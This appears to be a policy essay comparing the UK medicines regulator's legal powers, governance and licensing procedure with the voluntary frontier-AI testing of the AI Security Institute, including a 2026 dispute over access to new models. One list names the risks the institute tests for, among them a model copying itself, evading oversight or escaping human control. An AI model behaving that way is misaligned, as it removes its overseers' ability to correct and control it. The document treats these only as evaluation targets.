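# The MHRA as a model for a UK frontier AI testing agency

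## What the MHRA is, and what UK testing of frontier AI lacks

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), part of the Department of Health and Social Care, regulates medicines, medical devices and blood components for transfusion in the UK. The government created it on 1 April 2003 by merging the Medicines Control Agency, which licensed medicines, with the Medical Devices Agency, which oversaw equipment from syringes to pacemakers. With limited exceptions, a company needs a licence called a marketing authorisation before it can sell a medicine in the UK. The MHRA assesses the application, grants or refuses the licence, and monitors the medicine once patients are using it.

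No British body does the same for frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models, often before their release, but developers take part voluntarily and AISI cannot block a release. The weakness of that arrangement became public in September 2026, when news organisations reported that the White House had asked two American developers to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them.

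### The MHRA's work and size

The MHRA follows a product from early research to everyday use. It reports that in 2024–25 its staff assessed over 5,000 applications to run clinical trials and issued more than 2,000 marketing authorisation licences, 54 of them for new medicines. They also assessed over 101,000 reports of adverse drug reactions and around 56,000 incidents involving medical devices. The agency's laboratories tested more than 1,300 batches of vaccines and blood products that year, and its criminal enforcement unit pursues illegal sellers.

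The MHRA approved 921 medicinal products in 2025–26, according to the Research Quality Association, a professional body (*MHRA delivers record performance*, 2026). The two totals may not count the same thing, so the lower figure is not evidence of a slower year. The agency has more than a thousand staff and spends well over £100 million a year, much of it raised in fees from the companies it regulates.

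The MHRA already does some work on AI. In 2024–25 it launched a pilot regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, in which developers and the regulator try out products and rules together under supervision. The pilot had four projects on AI as a medical device. An assessor can check whether such software safely serves its stated medical purpose, but a frontier model has no single purpose to assess it against. This difference comes up wherever the comparison with medicines involves approval.

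### Agencies, departments and public bodies

An executive agency is a unit of a government department with its own chief executive, budget and accounts, but it remains legally part of the department. The head of an ordinary unit, such as a policy directorate, answers to more senior officials. The unit's money comes from the department's general budget, and ministers can rename it or redirect its work by announcement. A non-departmental public body is more independent of ministers. It has its own legal personality, usually from an Act of Parliament, so it can hold powers, sign contracts and defend a court case in its own name. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics, is an example. The MHRA resembles a separate organisation. It lays its own accounts before the House of Commons, and did so for 2024–25 under the Government Resources and Accounts Act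 2000 (MHRA, 2025). It also has a board with non-executive directors. The agenda in the MHRA's *Board Meeting Held in Public* (2026) included a report on finance and staffing and the approval of the annual report. But the agency and the health department are legally one body, and ministers hold the powers it uses to license medicines.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, around the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, they turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

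*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute is not a regulator, will not take responsibility for release decisions and will not designate any system as safe. It defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, which is neither a pass/fail test nor a condition of deployment. An MHRA assessment of a new medicine, by contrast, ends in a decision to grant or refuse a licence.

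Part of the reason was scientific. The same document warns that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities and may be unable to show that its safeguards work. A law giving AISI, or a successor, authority like the MHRA's could oblige developers to submit models for testing, but it could not make the tests good enough to support a decision on approval. The agency would still have to decide whether to approve each model.

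In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, his department announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle created a team on criminal misuse, covering chemical weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the narrower scope left a range of harms unaddressed. Kyle could make the change without legislation because no Act defined the institute's purpose.

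The AI Security Institute has large resources for a government research team. In mid-2026 it described itself as having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It was also distributing more than £15 million in research grants. Taxpayers fund the institute, and the developers whose models it tests pay no fee.

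The testing covers several kinds of risk:

- how far a model can assist cyber attacks;
- whether a developer's safeguards against misuse hold up;
- whether a model behaves as its developer intended (alignment), and whether people can keep control of it if it does not;
- whether it can do AI research unaided, copy itself or evade oversight;
- how it might influence people's views.

The institute's staff test models both before and after release. Other national institutes now use Inspect, its open-source framework for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release testing and attracting technical specialists into government on salaries below those in the private sector.

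In the summer of 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. In the same fact sheet, the Cabinet Office announced a new OneGov Delivery Agency to run recruitment, pensions, security vetting and similar services at arm's length, but it announced no such arrangement for AISI.

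The move had critics. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Soon after the move, at the end of September, Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work for unrelated personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

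None of these changes gave the institute legal powers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents by companies, or action when public and company assessments of a model differ. The MPs listed the lack of a power to obtain models and the lack of a power to halt deployment as separate gaps. A legal right to examine a model would not stop its developer from releasing it, whatever the examination found.

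In 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had failed to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite the promises at Bletchley, Computer Weekly reported. The government later promised the committee legislation that would set binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ministers described the second measure as a way to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers, so it might have secured the institute's legal status without giving it the power to demand anything from them. By November 2026 the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

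### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

The dispute began with Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American developer Anthropic launched on 1 September to approved partners only. Anthropic had let US bodies test the model before release but had declined to let AISI do so. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

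In September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He stressed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers still gave it a range of the most important models to test.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official said the government wanted to examine the models and secure American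 systems before partners received them. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The request may also explain the missing Mythos 5.1, though this is less certain. According to Mint, Anthropic appears to have complied. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, quoted in Greek in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. That is consistent with an existing restriction but does not prove one. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra does not contradict the official's description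 of a standing policy, since American testers could have finished first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters repeated the story, without confirmation from the White House or the companies, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports.

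On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). According to The Indian Express, the only model he named was Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, a company outside the reported White House request. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. His statement is good evidence that testing was under way, but much weaker evidence that AISI had received every model at issue in September. It also came too late for pre-release testing of some of them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had launched their new models on 22 September. Narayan was confident about the latest generation but conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any such outcome is.

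At the end of November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The law did not change, so companies could still decline.

### What the MHRA comparison can settle

The episode raises the question of which parts of the MHRA's design would help a British body that tests frontier models, and which would bring known faults. The MHRA combines legal powers, approval decisions before sale, fees from industry, a system for detecting harm after sale, and a particular degree of independence from ministers and companies. A government could copy some of these without the others.

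Agency status is the easiest part of the MHRA to copy and would do the least to address the events of September. If the Cabinet Office made AISI an executive agency, the institute would gain its own accounts, a chief executive with published responsibilities, and perhaps some protection from the next reorganisation, but no right to demand a model for testing. The MHRA's authority comes from medicines law, and agency status is only how the health department organises the staff who exercise that authority.

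The licensing power would have made more difference. A drug company, wherever it is based, has to bring the MHRA its evidence and get a licence before it can lawfully sell its product in the UK. AISI has had no such leverage. Yet a licensing rule would not have guaranteed British access in September, because an American developer under pressure from its own government could have kept the model off the UK market and accepted the lost sales. The rule would then also have harmed British users, by leaving them without the model. The Commons committee acknowledged this difficulty when it observed that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

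There are also reasons to be wary of using the MHRA as a model. It answers to ministers and depends on fees from companies whose products it judges. In 2020 the Cumberlege review, an independent inquiry, criticised how the agency handled harm to patients.

Proposals for stronger oversight of frontier AI in the UK mostly specify powers and give little detail on the form of the body that would hold them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) calls for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become an independent regulator under DSIT, a department that no longer exists. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* summarises a call for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for public release and intervene when harm appears. The Commons committee wants a statutory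 regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

As their sponsors or reporters describe them, none of these proposals uses the MHRA as its model. They resemble medicines regulation only in that a public authority would examine a product and could restrict its release. Writers who do model AI regulation on medicines have tended to look to the US Food and Drug Administration and the principle of approval before sale, without considering how the British agency works. In the 2023 founding document, ministers cited cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety as parallels for sharing information about AI risks, but not medicines.

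## How the agency exercises powers that belong to ministers

UK law gives ministers the power to license medicines. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a "licensing authority" grants, renews, varies, suspends and revokes licences. Regulation 6, *The licensing authority and the Ministers* (2022), defines that authority as the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care and the health minister of Northern Ireland, acting alone or together, and does not mention the MHRA.

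MHRA officials take most of the decisions. They sign the letters granting ordinary marketing authorisations on behalf of the Secretary of State, according to the MHRA's *FOI 24/018* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request.

### The Carltona principle

Officials can use a minister's powers under a principle the Court of Appeal set out in 1943. During the war the government had requisitioned a factory from a company called Carltona. The power to do so belonged to the Commissioners of Works, whose First Commissioner was a minister, but an assistant secretary in his ministry took the decision and the minister never looked at the case. The company argued that the minister should have considered the matter himself, and lost. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally. When a responsible official decides, the decision is constitutionally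 the minister's own, and the minister answers for it in Parliament.

The courts have since applied the principle to executive agencies. In *Castle v Crown Prosecution Service* (2014), a motorist appealed to the High Court against a speeding conviction. A team leader at the Highways Agency had signed the order setting the speed limit. The motorist argued that the agency was not an integral part of the Department for Transport, so its staff could not use the Secretary of State's power. Lord Justice Pitchford disagreed. Under the agency's framework document, the Secretary of State remained accountable to Parliament for its work, and Pitchford concluded that the agency was the department's alter ego.

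The MHRA also relies on the Carltona principle to take decisions on the Secretary of State's behalf, according to its then chief executive's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Dame June Munro Raine CBE* (Raine, 2025). She described the agency as "legally indistinguishable" from the Secretary of State but operationally independent.

MHRA officials can use the health secretary's powers because the health secretary is responsible for what they do. If a government made an agency very independent, the agency's officials might not be able to use a minister's powers in this way. In a 1996 case about the Benefits Agency, which the judges in *Castle* followed, Mr Justice Latham warned that ministers might one day set up an agency for which they could no longer sensibly answer to Parliament.

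Parliament can also require a minister to decide in person. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams appealed to the UK Supreme Court against his convictions for trying to escape from detention in 1973 and 1974. The law allowed detention without trial where it appeared to the Secretary of State that a person was involved in terrorism, but a more junior minister had signed the order for Adams. The court held that the wording required the Secretary of State to consider the case himself. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that a court should examine the legislation's structure and wording and the gravity of the consequences. He also noted that there was no evidence the task would have overburdened the Secretary of State.

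On these tests the MHRA's position looks secure, because nobody could expect a health secretary to study the evidence for more than 2,000 licences a year. Officials' use of a power to block the release of frontier models would be easier to challenge, because developers release far fewer of them and each refusal could have serious commercial and diplomatic consequences. If an Act gave the power to a Secretary of State without mentioning officials, a developer could plausibly argue that the minister had to decide personally. Parliament could prevent that dispute with a clause that expressly allowed officials of the testing body to decide.

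### Decisions that ministers have taken themselves

The Carltona principle takes no power away from the minister. A health secretary could lawfully decide a licence application, or direct officials how to decide it, as long as they followed the procedures in the regulations and acted reasonably. The main restraint is political. In its framework agreement with the MHRA, the health department recognises the agency as an independent regulator with operational autonomy in its regulatory decisions (DHSC, 2024). But the agreement confers no legal powers or responsibilities, and the agency could hardly sue to enforce it, because the agency and the department are one legal person.

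At least two ministers have taken licensing decisions themselves. One was Kenneth Clarke, the minister of health, who in 1982 rejected the Committee on Safety of Medicines' advice to license the injectable contraceptive Depo-Provera for long-term use. He told MPs in May that the risk appeared to outweigh the benefit and that the committee had been very guarded (Hansard, 1982). The manufacturer, Upjohn, contested the refusal, and by November an independent panel was hearing the case in public (Hansard, 1982).

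Clarke published the panel's report in April 1984 (Hansard, 1984). He then reversed his decision and agreed to grant the drug its long-term licence, with warnings to doctors to use it only as a last resort, according to a press report of the time, NZPA-AAP's *U.K. approves controversial contraceptive*. So a minister could override the experts, but the company had a right to a hearing, and the outcome changed his mind.

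The Covid-19 pandemic led to a much larger exception. In September 2020 the agency and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, agreed that the agency should not decide on Covid-19 products in the usual way. The MHRA (2025) told the Covid-19 inquiry that a "Licensing Minister" took all those decisions instead, on advice from the agency and its independent expert commission.

*Sixth Witness Statement of Clara Swinson* (2025), by a director-general at the department, states that the department gave the job of approving vaccines to a separate minister to avoid a conflict of interest. The separation was incomplete, because Lord Bethell, who approved the first vaccines, is also on Swinson's list of the ministers most involved in vaccines and treatments. His ordinary brief was technology, innovation and life sciences.

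Bethell seems to have relied heavily on the agency. Its officials sent him their submission on the Pfizer vaccine on 30 November 2020, and the authorisation came the next day. That day he also wrote to the deputy chief medical officer about the approval, and the inquiry later published an extract of the letter (Bethell, 2025). Authorisation took one day for the AstraZeneca vaccine, two for the Moderna vaccine, and about two weeks for Flublok, a Sanofi flu vaccine that officials also submitted to him. All four received temporary authorisations rather than marketing authorisations. The law allows temporary authorisations in response to threats such as a pandemic.

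A minister who decides on a vaccine in a day has no time to assess the trials himself, so he is accepting or rejecting a recommendation. In neither episode did a minister overrule the MHRA, since Clarke acted two decades before the government created it and Bethell approved all four products that its officials listed. But both show that ministers can use the power themselves when they think a decision is sensitive enough, and a dispute with Washington over an American AI model could easily qualify.

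### The framework agreement

The March 2024 agreement divides responsibility for the MHRA as follows.

| Who | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Secretary of State | Answers to Parliament for the agency; sets its objectives, its financial framework and the policy it works within; appoints the chair and non-executive directors |
| Permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant | Appoints the chief executive, after consulting the minister and the chair; designates the chief executive as accounting officer; answers to Parliament for any public funding the agency receives |
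| Sponsor team, under the department's director of medicines | Handles daily contact; checks performance and spending against plans; advises the minister about the agency |
| Chief executive | Runs the agency and takes final decisions; as accounting officer, is personally responsible for its use of public money |

As accounting officer, the MHRA's chief executive has to ensure that spending is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. The chief executive signs the accounts and can face questions from the Commons Public Accounts Committee, normally alongside the permanent secretary. The chief executive also has a right of direct access to the Secretary of State and the Chief Medical Officer.

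The agreement is inconsistent about whether ministers must approve the agency's plans. Under the Secretary of State's duties, ministers set objectives by approving the corporate and business plans. Under the section on planning, those plans do not need ministerial approval, and the director of medicines approves them after consulting ministers where appropriate. The agreement is clearer about reserve powers. If the Secretary of State thinks the agency is failing, ministers can require it to take particular steps. If the agency does not take them, the Secretary of State can arrange for another body to help carry out its functions.

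Most of the practical limits concern money and people. The agency needs approval from the department, and in many cases from the Treasury or the Cabinet Office as well, before it can:

- spend outside its approved budget or the limits in its delegation letter;
- spend on anything novel or contentious, or likely to bring significant future costs;
- make a significant change to the scale or funding of a scheme that the department has already approved;
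- spend more than £100,000 on a communications project;
- change its staff's pay terms, or make redundancy payments;
- recruit anyone on a salary above £150,000.

The MHRA must consult the Department of Health and Social Care before it creates, regrades or cuts senior civil service posts. Ministers set the fees companies pay for its statutory services, and the Secretary of State needs the Treasury's consent before putting any change to Parliament.

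The agreement lets the agency publish its scientific judgement of the evidence on regulatory matters, subject to confidentiality law. Its press officers can discuss operational, routine or technical questions without permission, but they must consult the relevant communications teams in advance on anything that affects the government. Both sides have promised to avoid surprising each other.

### The board and the annual review

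The MHRA has a unitary board, on which executives and non-executives sit together. According to *Agency Board Terms of Reference* (McGurry, 2024), it has up to eight non-executive directors and an equal number of executives, under a non-executive chair. It meets at least nine times a year and often broadcasts its meetings to the public online. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the non-executives, and the chief executive chooses the executive members from the agency's executive committee.

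If everyone attended and voted on those lines, the outsiders would win by nine votes to eight. But they could not bind the chief executive, because the board is advisory. Its non-executive members have no decision-making authority, and it takes no part in decisions on particular medicines or devices. It approves the corporate plan and the agency's appetite for risk, and it holds the executives to account for their performance. Under the framework agreement, the department expects the chief executive to follow the board's advice, but the chief executive makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

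If the board favours a transaction that the chief executive considers improper, unethical or poor value, the chief executive should reject it and explain why in writing to the chair and the permanent secretary, with a copy to the Treasury. The board can then prevail only if the minister formally directs the chief executive to proceed.

The non-executives' job security is uncertain. Under the framework agreement, the Secretary of State can remove them for misbehaviour or failure to do their duties. In McGurry's version, the Secretary of State can end an appointment for any reason with three months' notice. A director who wanted to criticise ministers in public would have to consider this broader power.

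A minister reviews the agency's performance in person once a year. DHSC's *Annual accountability review minutes 2024 to 2025* record a meeting on 29 October 2025 between Zubir Ahmed, a junior health minister, and the agency's leaders, including the chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, and the chair, Anthony Harnden. Tallon reported that the agency was now meeting all its statutory targets, including those for how quickly it authorises clinical trials and approves licences, after a difficult period following Brexit and the pandemic.

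Ahmed asked for a separate meeting on patient safety. He offered to help with international co-operation and with the agency's difficulties in getting data for safety monitoring. When Tallon raised concerns about RegulatoryConnect, an IT programme the agency is developing, Ahmed promised a formal reply to the advice he had received. The minutes record no discussion of whether to approve any particular medicine.

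DHSC's own published notes suggest that ministers ask about speed, money, safety systems and large projects. But the notes are brief and cover one meeting, so they cannot show whether ministers or their advisers raise individual products at other times. Publishing them does help hold both sides to what they said, since anyone can check a year later whether Ahmed's promised help arrived.

### What agency status would change for AISI

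The Cabinet Office could make AISI an executive agency without an Act of Parliament. Executive agency is an administrative classification, and DHSC itself set up the MHRA. By converting the institute, ministers could:

- appoint a chief executive as its accounting officer, with personal responsibility for its money;
- have it publish separate annual accounts, which the Comptroller and Auditor General would audit;
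- publish a framework agreement that fixed its purpose, the limits of ministerial involvement and its freedom to publish test results;
- create a board with outside members, and publish minutes of its meetings and of an annual review with the minister.

Some of this would be an improvement. When Peter Kyle narrowed the institute's remit in 2025, he had no published agreement to amend. If one existed, a later minister would have to change it openly. Separate accounts would show how much the institute spends on testing and how much on research grants, although the Cabinet Office would probably still include them in its own, as DHSC does with the MHRA's.

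None of these steps would oblige a developer to cooperate. Only an Act, or regulations made under one, could give ministers or the institute the power to:

- compel a developer to hand over a model, or information about it, for testing;
- delay or forbid a model's release;
- charge developers compulsory fees;
- impose penalties on developers that refuse or mislead the testers.

Officials also do not need to work in an agency to use a minister's powers. The official whose decision was challenged in the Carltona case worked in an ordinary ministry. If Parliament gave a minister the power to demand models for testing, AISI staff could use it from inside the Cabinet Office as soon as the Act came into force, unless its wording required the minister to decide personally.

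A government with little parliamentary time could convert AISI into an agency first and legislate later, gaining clearer lines of responsibility in the meantime. But ministers could present the new agency as a regulator before it had any regulatory power.

Converting AISI into an agency like the MHRA would not make its files more secure from ministers. DHSC has a right of access to all the MHRA's records and staff for any purpose. The same clause in an agreement for AISI would let Cabinet Office officials see whatever a developer had told the testers about an unreleased model. They can probably see it already, because the institute is part of their department, so conversion would not change a developer's risk of leaks unless the agreement set tighter limits on access than the MHRA's does.

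### Pay and the competition for staff

AISI competes for researchers with AI laboratories, which can offer experienced people far more than the civil service does. Agency status would do little about this. The MHRA's staff are civil servants in the health department, within a structure that the department and the Treasury approve. Most have standard pay and pensions, but some scientists are on NHS or older laboratory terms. AISI already belongs to a department, so becoming an agency would neither tighten nor remove these limits.

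The approval rule for high salaries would cause the most trouble for an AI testing agency. To pay a recruit more than £150,000, an MHRA manager needs agreement from DHSC and then from the Treasury. This may rarely affect the hiring of medicines assessors, but it could apply to many of the senior machine-learning researchers AISI most wants, and a candidate with a private offer may not wait for two approvals.

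AISI has so far built up its technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Part of the attraction may be the chance to work on unreleased models, which is rare outside the laboratories, so losing access to those models could hurt recruitment as well as testing. Headcount excludes people who turned down offers and is a poor guide to how long the best researchers stay.

The MHRA has also struggled to keep senior specialists. At least ten of the officials Raine listed as central to its pandemic work left between March 2021 and January 2023, including the head of the team that handled Covid-19 vaccine authorisations. By September 2024 the team head and one other had returned, and a third was working for the agency as a contractor. Raine gives few reasons for the departures, and the agency went through a major restructuring in the same period, so they are poor evidence about pay.

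Losing staff would harm AISI more if it became a regulator. A research team can postpone a project when an expert leaves, but a regulator still has to reach a decision on the model under review and may have to defend it in court. If the Cabinet Office thinks pay is the obstacle, it can ask the Treasury for special terms for AISI's technical staff now, without creating an agency first.

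## How medicines and devices reach the market

A company usually spends many years developing a medicine before MHRA officials sign a licence for it on a minister's behalf. The company pays for the laboratory work, runs the trials and compiles the results. The MHRA decides whether the trials may go ahead, reviews the evidence they produce and judges whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. It does not run its own trials of medicines awaiting a licence.

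### Trials and early advice

Before the company gives the tablet to its first volunteer, the MHRA must authorise the trial and a research ethics committee must approve it. Assessors have 30 days for their initial review of an application. They study the laboratory and animal results, the proposed doses and the plans for protecting participants. In its results report for 2025–26, the MHRA promised to assess phase 1 trials, the earliest studies in people, within 14 days. It also promised to let organisers of low-risk trials start after notifying the agency, without waiting for approval. New clinical trials regulations came into force on 28 April 2026.

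Assessors can insist on changes to a trial. In 2026 they questioned the design of PATHWAYS, a trial of puberty blockers in young people, and took independent experts' advice on participants' safety. According to the chief executive's July report to the MHRA board, the agency and the trial's sponsor then agreed a modified protocol with stronger safeguards.

The company proposes whom to recruit for a trial, which affects what the evidence can show. Lawrence Tallon told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026) that the MHRA had looked at five years of UK trial data and found that women of childbearing potential made up fewer than 30% of participants, and pregnant or breastfeeding women fewer than 1%. Doctors who prescribe to these women therefore have much weaker evidence to go on.

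A company can also ask the MHRA in advance what evidence it would accept. At a formal meeting, the company describes its product and planned trials, and agency staff explain which results they would look for. This makes a wasted trial less likely, but the agency also helps shape studies it will later judge.

### The dossier and the clock

Once the trials are complete, the company files an electronic dossier in an international format, the Common Technical Document. The dossier covers how the company makes the tablet consistently, what the laboratory and animal studies found, and what happened to people in the trials. According to the MHRA's *Apply for a licence to market a medicine in the UK*, staff reject an incomplete submission and explain why, and the company must file the whole application again.

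The MHRA's *National assessment procedure for medicines* sets the timetable. For a tablet with a new active substance, it runs as follows:

- By day 90, assessors send the company a single list of questions about the whole dossier and stop the clock. The company has six months to answer.
- By day 150, they finish assessing the answers. If these settle every question, the agency carries out final checks and grants the licence.
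- If only minor issues remain, assessors send a second list and stop the clock again. The company has three months to reply.
- If a major objection remains, the application goes to the Commission on Human Medicines for advice.
- By day 210, the agency makes its final decision.

The 210 days exclude the time the company spends answering. A company that took its full six months to answer and then its full three would wait about 16 months. The NHS Innovation Service's *Regulation* gives 6 to 12 months as the usual range. The agency has the same 210-day limit for established medicines, such as new versions of drugs already on the market, but normally sends only one list of questions. It can fast-track an application in a public health emergency or a shortage of an essential medicine, at no extra charge.

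### What the agency checks for itself

The agency's assessors mostly read and question what the company has submitted. The agency can also check the company's account in two ways. Its inspectors visit factories, laboratories and trial sites, where they can compare records with what the company reported. Its own laboratories test batches of vaccines and blood products before they go on sale.

In 2026 these laboratories found that a batch of a coagulation factor, a medicine that helps blood to clot, fell short of UK potency standards, which the manufacturer had missed. The batch never reached UK patients, according to the chief executive's report to the MHRA board. The case shows that the agency's tests can find faults that the paperwork does not reveal, although a single case cannot show how often manufacturers miss them.

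Batch testing can establish that a vial contains what is listed on its label, at the right strength. Only a trial can show whether the medicine works in patients, and the agency depends on the company's research for that evidence.

### The Commission on Human Medicines

The Commission on Human Medicines (CHM) is a statutory committee of outside experts, mostly doctors and scientists, who advise on whether medicines are safe, effective and well made. It replaced the Committee on Safety of Medicines, whose advice on Depo-Provera Kenneth Clarke rejected. Assessors can consult the CHM or its specialist advisory groups at any point in the first 90 days.

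The most important role of the Commission on Human Medicines (CHM) is in refusals. If the CHM provisionally thinks it may be unable to recommend a licence, it writes to the company with its reasons. The company has 28 days to say whether it wants to respond in writing or in person, and a further six months to make its case. The CHM then gives its final advice and the MHRA decides. Officials can refuse a licence without that advice only if the application is technically incomplete or the company has missed a deadline for answering questions.

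The commission's code of practice bars its members from holding current personal interests in the pharmaceutical industry, such as shares or consultancy fees. Members must also declare indirect interests, such as company funding for their university department, and these can exclude them from a discussion. Members of the specialist groups may have industry ties, since a ban would rule out many of the people who know most about a new kind of treatment. They must declare those ties and stay out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

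MHRA staff must declare conflicts of interest every year. By 23 June 2026, more than three weeks after the deadline, only 64% had done so, according to a performance report to the agency's board. The figure was 65% in the group that handles licensing. Staff who declare late may have no conflicts, but the agency cannot manage any that it does not know about.

### Grounds for refusal and withdrawal

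Under regulation 58 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, the licensing authority may grant a licence only if it thinks that:

- the applicant has established that the medicine works;
- its positive effects outweigh the risks to patients and the public;
- the application and its supporting material meet the legal requirements;
- the medicine's composition matches the description in the application.

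The wording of the first test puts the burden of proof on the company, so officials can refuse the tablet without showing that it is useless.

For the second test, assessors compare the size and certainty of the benefit with the frequency and severity of the side effects, without a set formula. The acceptable balance depends on the disease. They might accept severe nausea and a risk of infection in a drug that prolongs the lives of people with advanced cancer, but not in a hay fever tablet. They do not consider price. In England a separate body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), judges whether a medicine is worth its cost to the NHS. Since April 2026 companies have been able to go through both processes at once, which Tallon told the Lords committee should bring medicines to patients three to six months sooner.

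Regulation 68 allows the licensing authority to suspend, vary or revoke a licence later. It can act if it thinks the medicine is harmful, does not work, or has risks that outweigh its benefits. It can also act if the company supplied incorrect information or broke a condition of the licence. In each case, the agency first needs evidence that something has changed since approval.

### Conditions, changes and appeals

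If the MHRA approves the heart tablet, it sends the company a letter setting out the licence's expiry date and any conditions, such as a further safety study. The agency can also grant a new medicine a conditional authorisation, in which case it reviews the evidence every year. Within 30 days of licensing a new active substance, the agency publishes a report on its assessment, with commercially confidential material removed.

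The company needs permission for later changes to the product, which regulators call variations. Using the tablet for a second disease, for example, would require a major variation, which has a 90-day limit. Smaller changes have a 30-day limit. Variations can change a medicine's uses, warnings and manufacture while its name stays the same.

A company that is refused a licence can ask for a review under Schedule 11 of the regulations. It can also go to the High Court, which would consider whether the decision was lawful and leave the science to the regulator. The agency publishes a report on a refusal once any appeal is over. It doesn't publish one if the company withdrew its application before the final decision, so a company that expects to be refused can keep the agency's objections from the public.

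### Relying on foreign regulators

Many medicines reach the MHRA after another regulator has approved them. Since January 2024, companies have been able to submit these medicines through the International Recognition Procedure, in which the agency builds on the foreign regulator's assessment. Under the September 2025 version of the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, the agency accepts decisions from regulators in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, and the European Union and its associated states.

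The company can use the 60-day route, Recognition A, if the foreign approval is less than two years old, the manufacturing process is the same and none of a long list of complications applies. The 110-day route, Recognition B, covers approvals up to ten years old and harder cases, including gene therapies and medicines that are the first to work in a particular way. If major objections remain at day 110, the agency asks the CHM for advice and moves the application to the ordinary 210-day timetable.

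Several rules protect the agency from accepting a weak decision:

- The foreign regulator must have carried out a full review of its own, so a company cannot use an approval that was itself based on someone else's.
- Emergency approvals do not qualify.
- The company must reveal whether any of the other listed regulators has refused the product or withdrawn its licence.
- The company must hand over the foreign regulator's assessment reports in English and, under supplementary guidance from the MHRA, with nothing but personal information blacked out.

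The MHRA can still reject an application made under the international recognition procedure. The first medicine approved under the procedure was Xgeva, a bone cancer drug made by Amgen (Eglovitch, 2024, *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*). According to Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*, the official who ran the procedure said companies relying on the European Medicines Agency could expect approval within 60 days, while those relying on other regulators might wait longer.

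Through the Access Consortium, regulators in the UK, Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide the assessment of a new medicine between them. They send the company one joint list of questions, but each country makes its own decision.

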